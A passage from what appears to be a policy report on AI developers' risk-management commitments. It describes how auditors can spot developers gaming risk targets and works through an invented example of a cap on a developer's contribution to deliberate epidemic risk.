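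A developer that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51%. The improvement would be largest in governance, where the combined best practices score 75% and the median is 20%. In risk analysis and evaluation, the combined best practices score 28%. Developers could therefore follow existing examples to appoint risk officers and auditors, but they have few good examples of how to set a risk limit and measure risk against it.

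These scores are based on companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present but did not judge its quality. Some of them had also helped write the risk management framework that the criteria come from. The scores are now a year old, and Anthropic has replaced the policy that scored highest.

### Four ways compliance can mislead

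A developer can pass or fail a test of its target for reasons that have little to do with its own safety. Each of the four cases below leaves a sign an auditor can look for.

| Problem | Sign |
|---|---|
| The developer has inflated its estimate of background risk | The estimate is well above those of people with no stake in the result, or rises just when the developer needs more room |
| The developer has changed the baseline without announcing it | Added risk falls between reports, although neither the models nor the safeguards have become safer |
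| The developer meets the target because others got worse | Added risk falls after a rival's release, while total risk stays the same or rises |
| No one could meet the target | A developer with no risk of its own would still fail |

Under a cap on total risk, the auditor should look for the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. In either case, the simplest remedy is for the government to publish one estimate and require every developer to use it, much as reactor safety goals rely on public death statistics.

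An auditor can detect a change of baseline by recalculating an old result. Suppose a developer reported last year that its model added 0.30 percentage points of risk, and reports this year that a new model adds 0.08. The auditor finds that last year's baseline was the technology of 2023, while this year's is the best models available. On the new baseline, the old model would have added only 0.05 points, so the new model is more dangerous than the old one. Illinois will require developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. The EU Code also requires a record of changes. The AI Office sees the full version, but the public may get only a summary.

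If a developer is under its limit because a rival has been careless, the auditor should look at the developer's own risk as well as its added risk. Own risk can also fall when a rival is careless, because attackers may switch to the rival's model. The target therefore has to state what the auditor should assume about which developer's model attackers will use.

If no developer could meet a target, the regulator is at fault. It can only find every developer in breach or excuse them all, and either way it doesn't learn which ones are careful. It can avoid this by checking in advance whether a developer that added no risk of its own would meet the target.

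### A specimen target

The following target combines a cap on each developer with a separate limit for government, as suggested earlier. The numbers are invented.

| Element | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Harm | An epidemic that someone starts deliberately and that kills at least 1 million people |
| Period | The calendar year 2027, counting attacks that begin in that year |
| Actor | The developer and its subsidiaries, for all the models they run and all the weights they have published |
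| Limit | An own risk of at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence |
| Baseline | Today's world, assuming that attackers do not leave the developer's models for a rival's with weaker safeguards |
| Evidence | Capability tests without safeguards, attacks on the safeguards, and a risk model, all checked by an auditor whose pay does not depend on the result |
| Trigger for revision | A new model, a serious failure of safeguards, or a government estimate that total risk could exceed 1% |

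Suppose a developer runs one model on its own servers and has published the weights of an older, weaker one. Its risk model estimates that four groups a year would try to use the hosted model for such an attack. The filters would let 5% of them through, and each group that got through would have a 0.2% chance of success:

4 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.04%

Two more groups would use the published model, which has no working safeguards but gives less help, so each has a 0.02% chance of success. That adds another 0.04%, for a total of 0.08%. The developer's best estimate is therefore within the limit.

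However, the target requires 95% confidence, and the auditor finds that the tests support this only for the filters letting through no more than 10% of groups. If we treat the other estimates as certain for simplicity, the hosted model's risk could be as high as 0.08% and the total as high as 0.12%, so the developer misses the target. It could meet the target by checking its customers' identities, if that reduced the number of groups able to reach the hosted model from four to two. The cautious estimate would then be 0.04% for each model, or 0.08% in total.

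Suppose that, before the developer makes this change, a careless rival releases a similar model and half of the groups using each of the developer's models switch to it. Without the specimen's rule on baselines, the developer's cautious estimate would fall from 0.12% to 0.06%, and the developer would pass without having improved anything. Under the rule, the auditor still counts all six groups, so the developer has to check its customers' identities or find another way to comply.

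Government separately calculates the total risk. In the earlier risk budget, with hazards outside the regulated developers at 0.4% and five developers at the cap, the total was at most 0.9%. If those outside hazards rise to 0.6%, the total could reach 1.1%, which triggers a revision. Government could then lower each developer's cap to 0.08%. The developer in the example would have broken no rule before the change, and with its identity checks in place, it would just meet the new limit.
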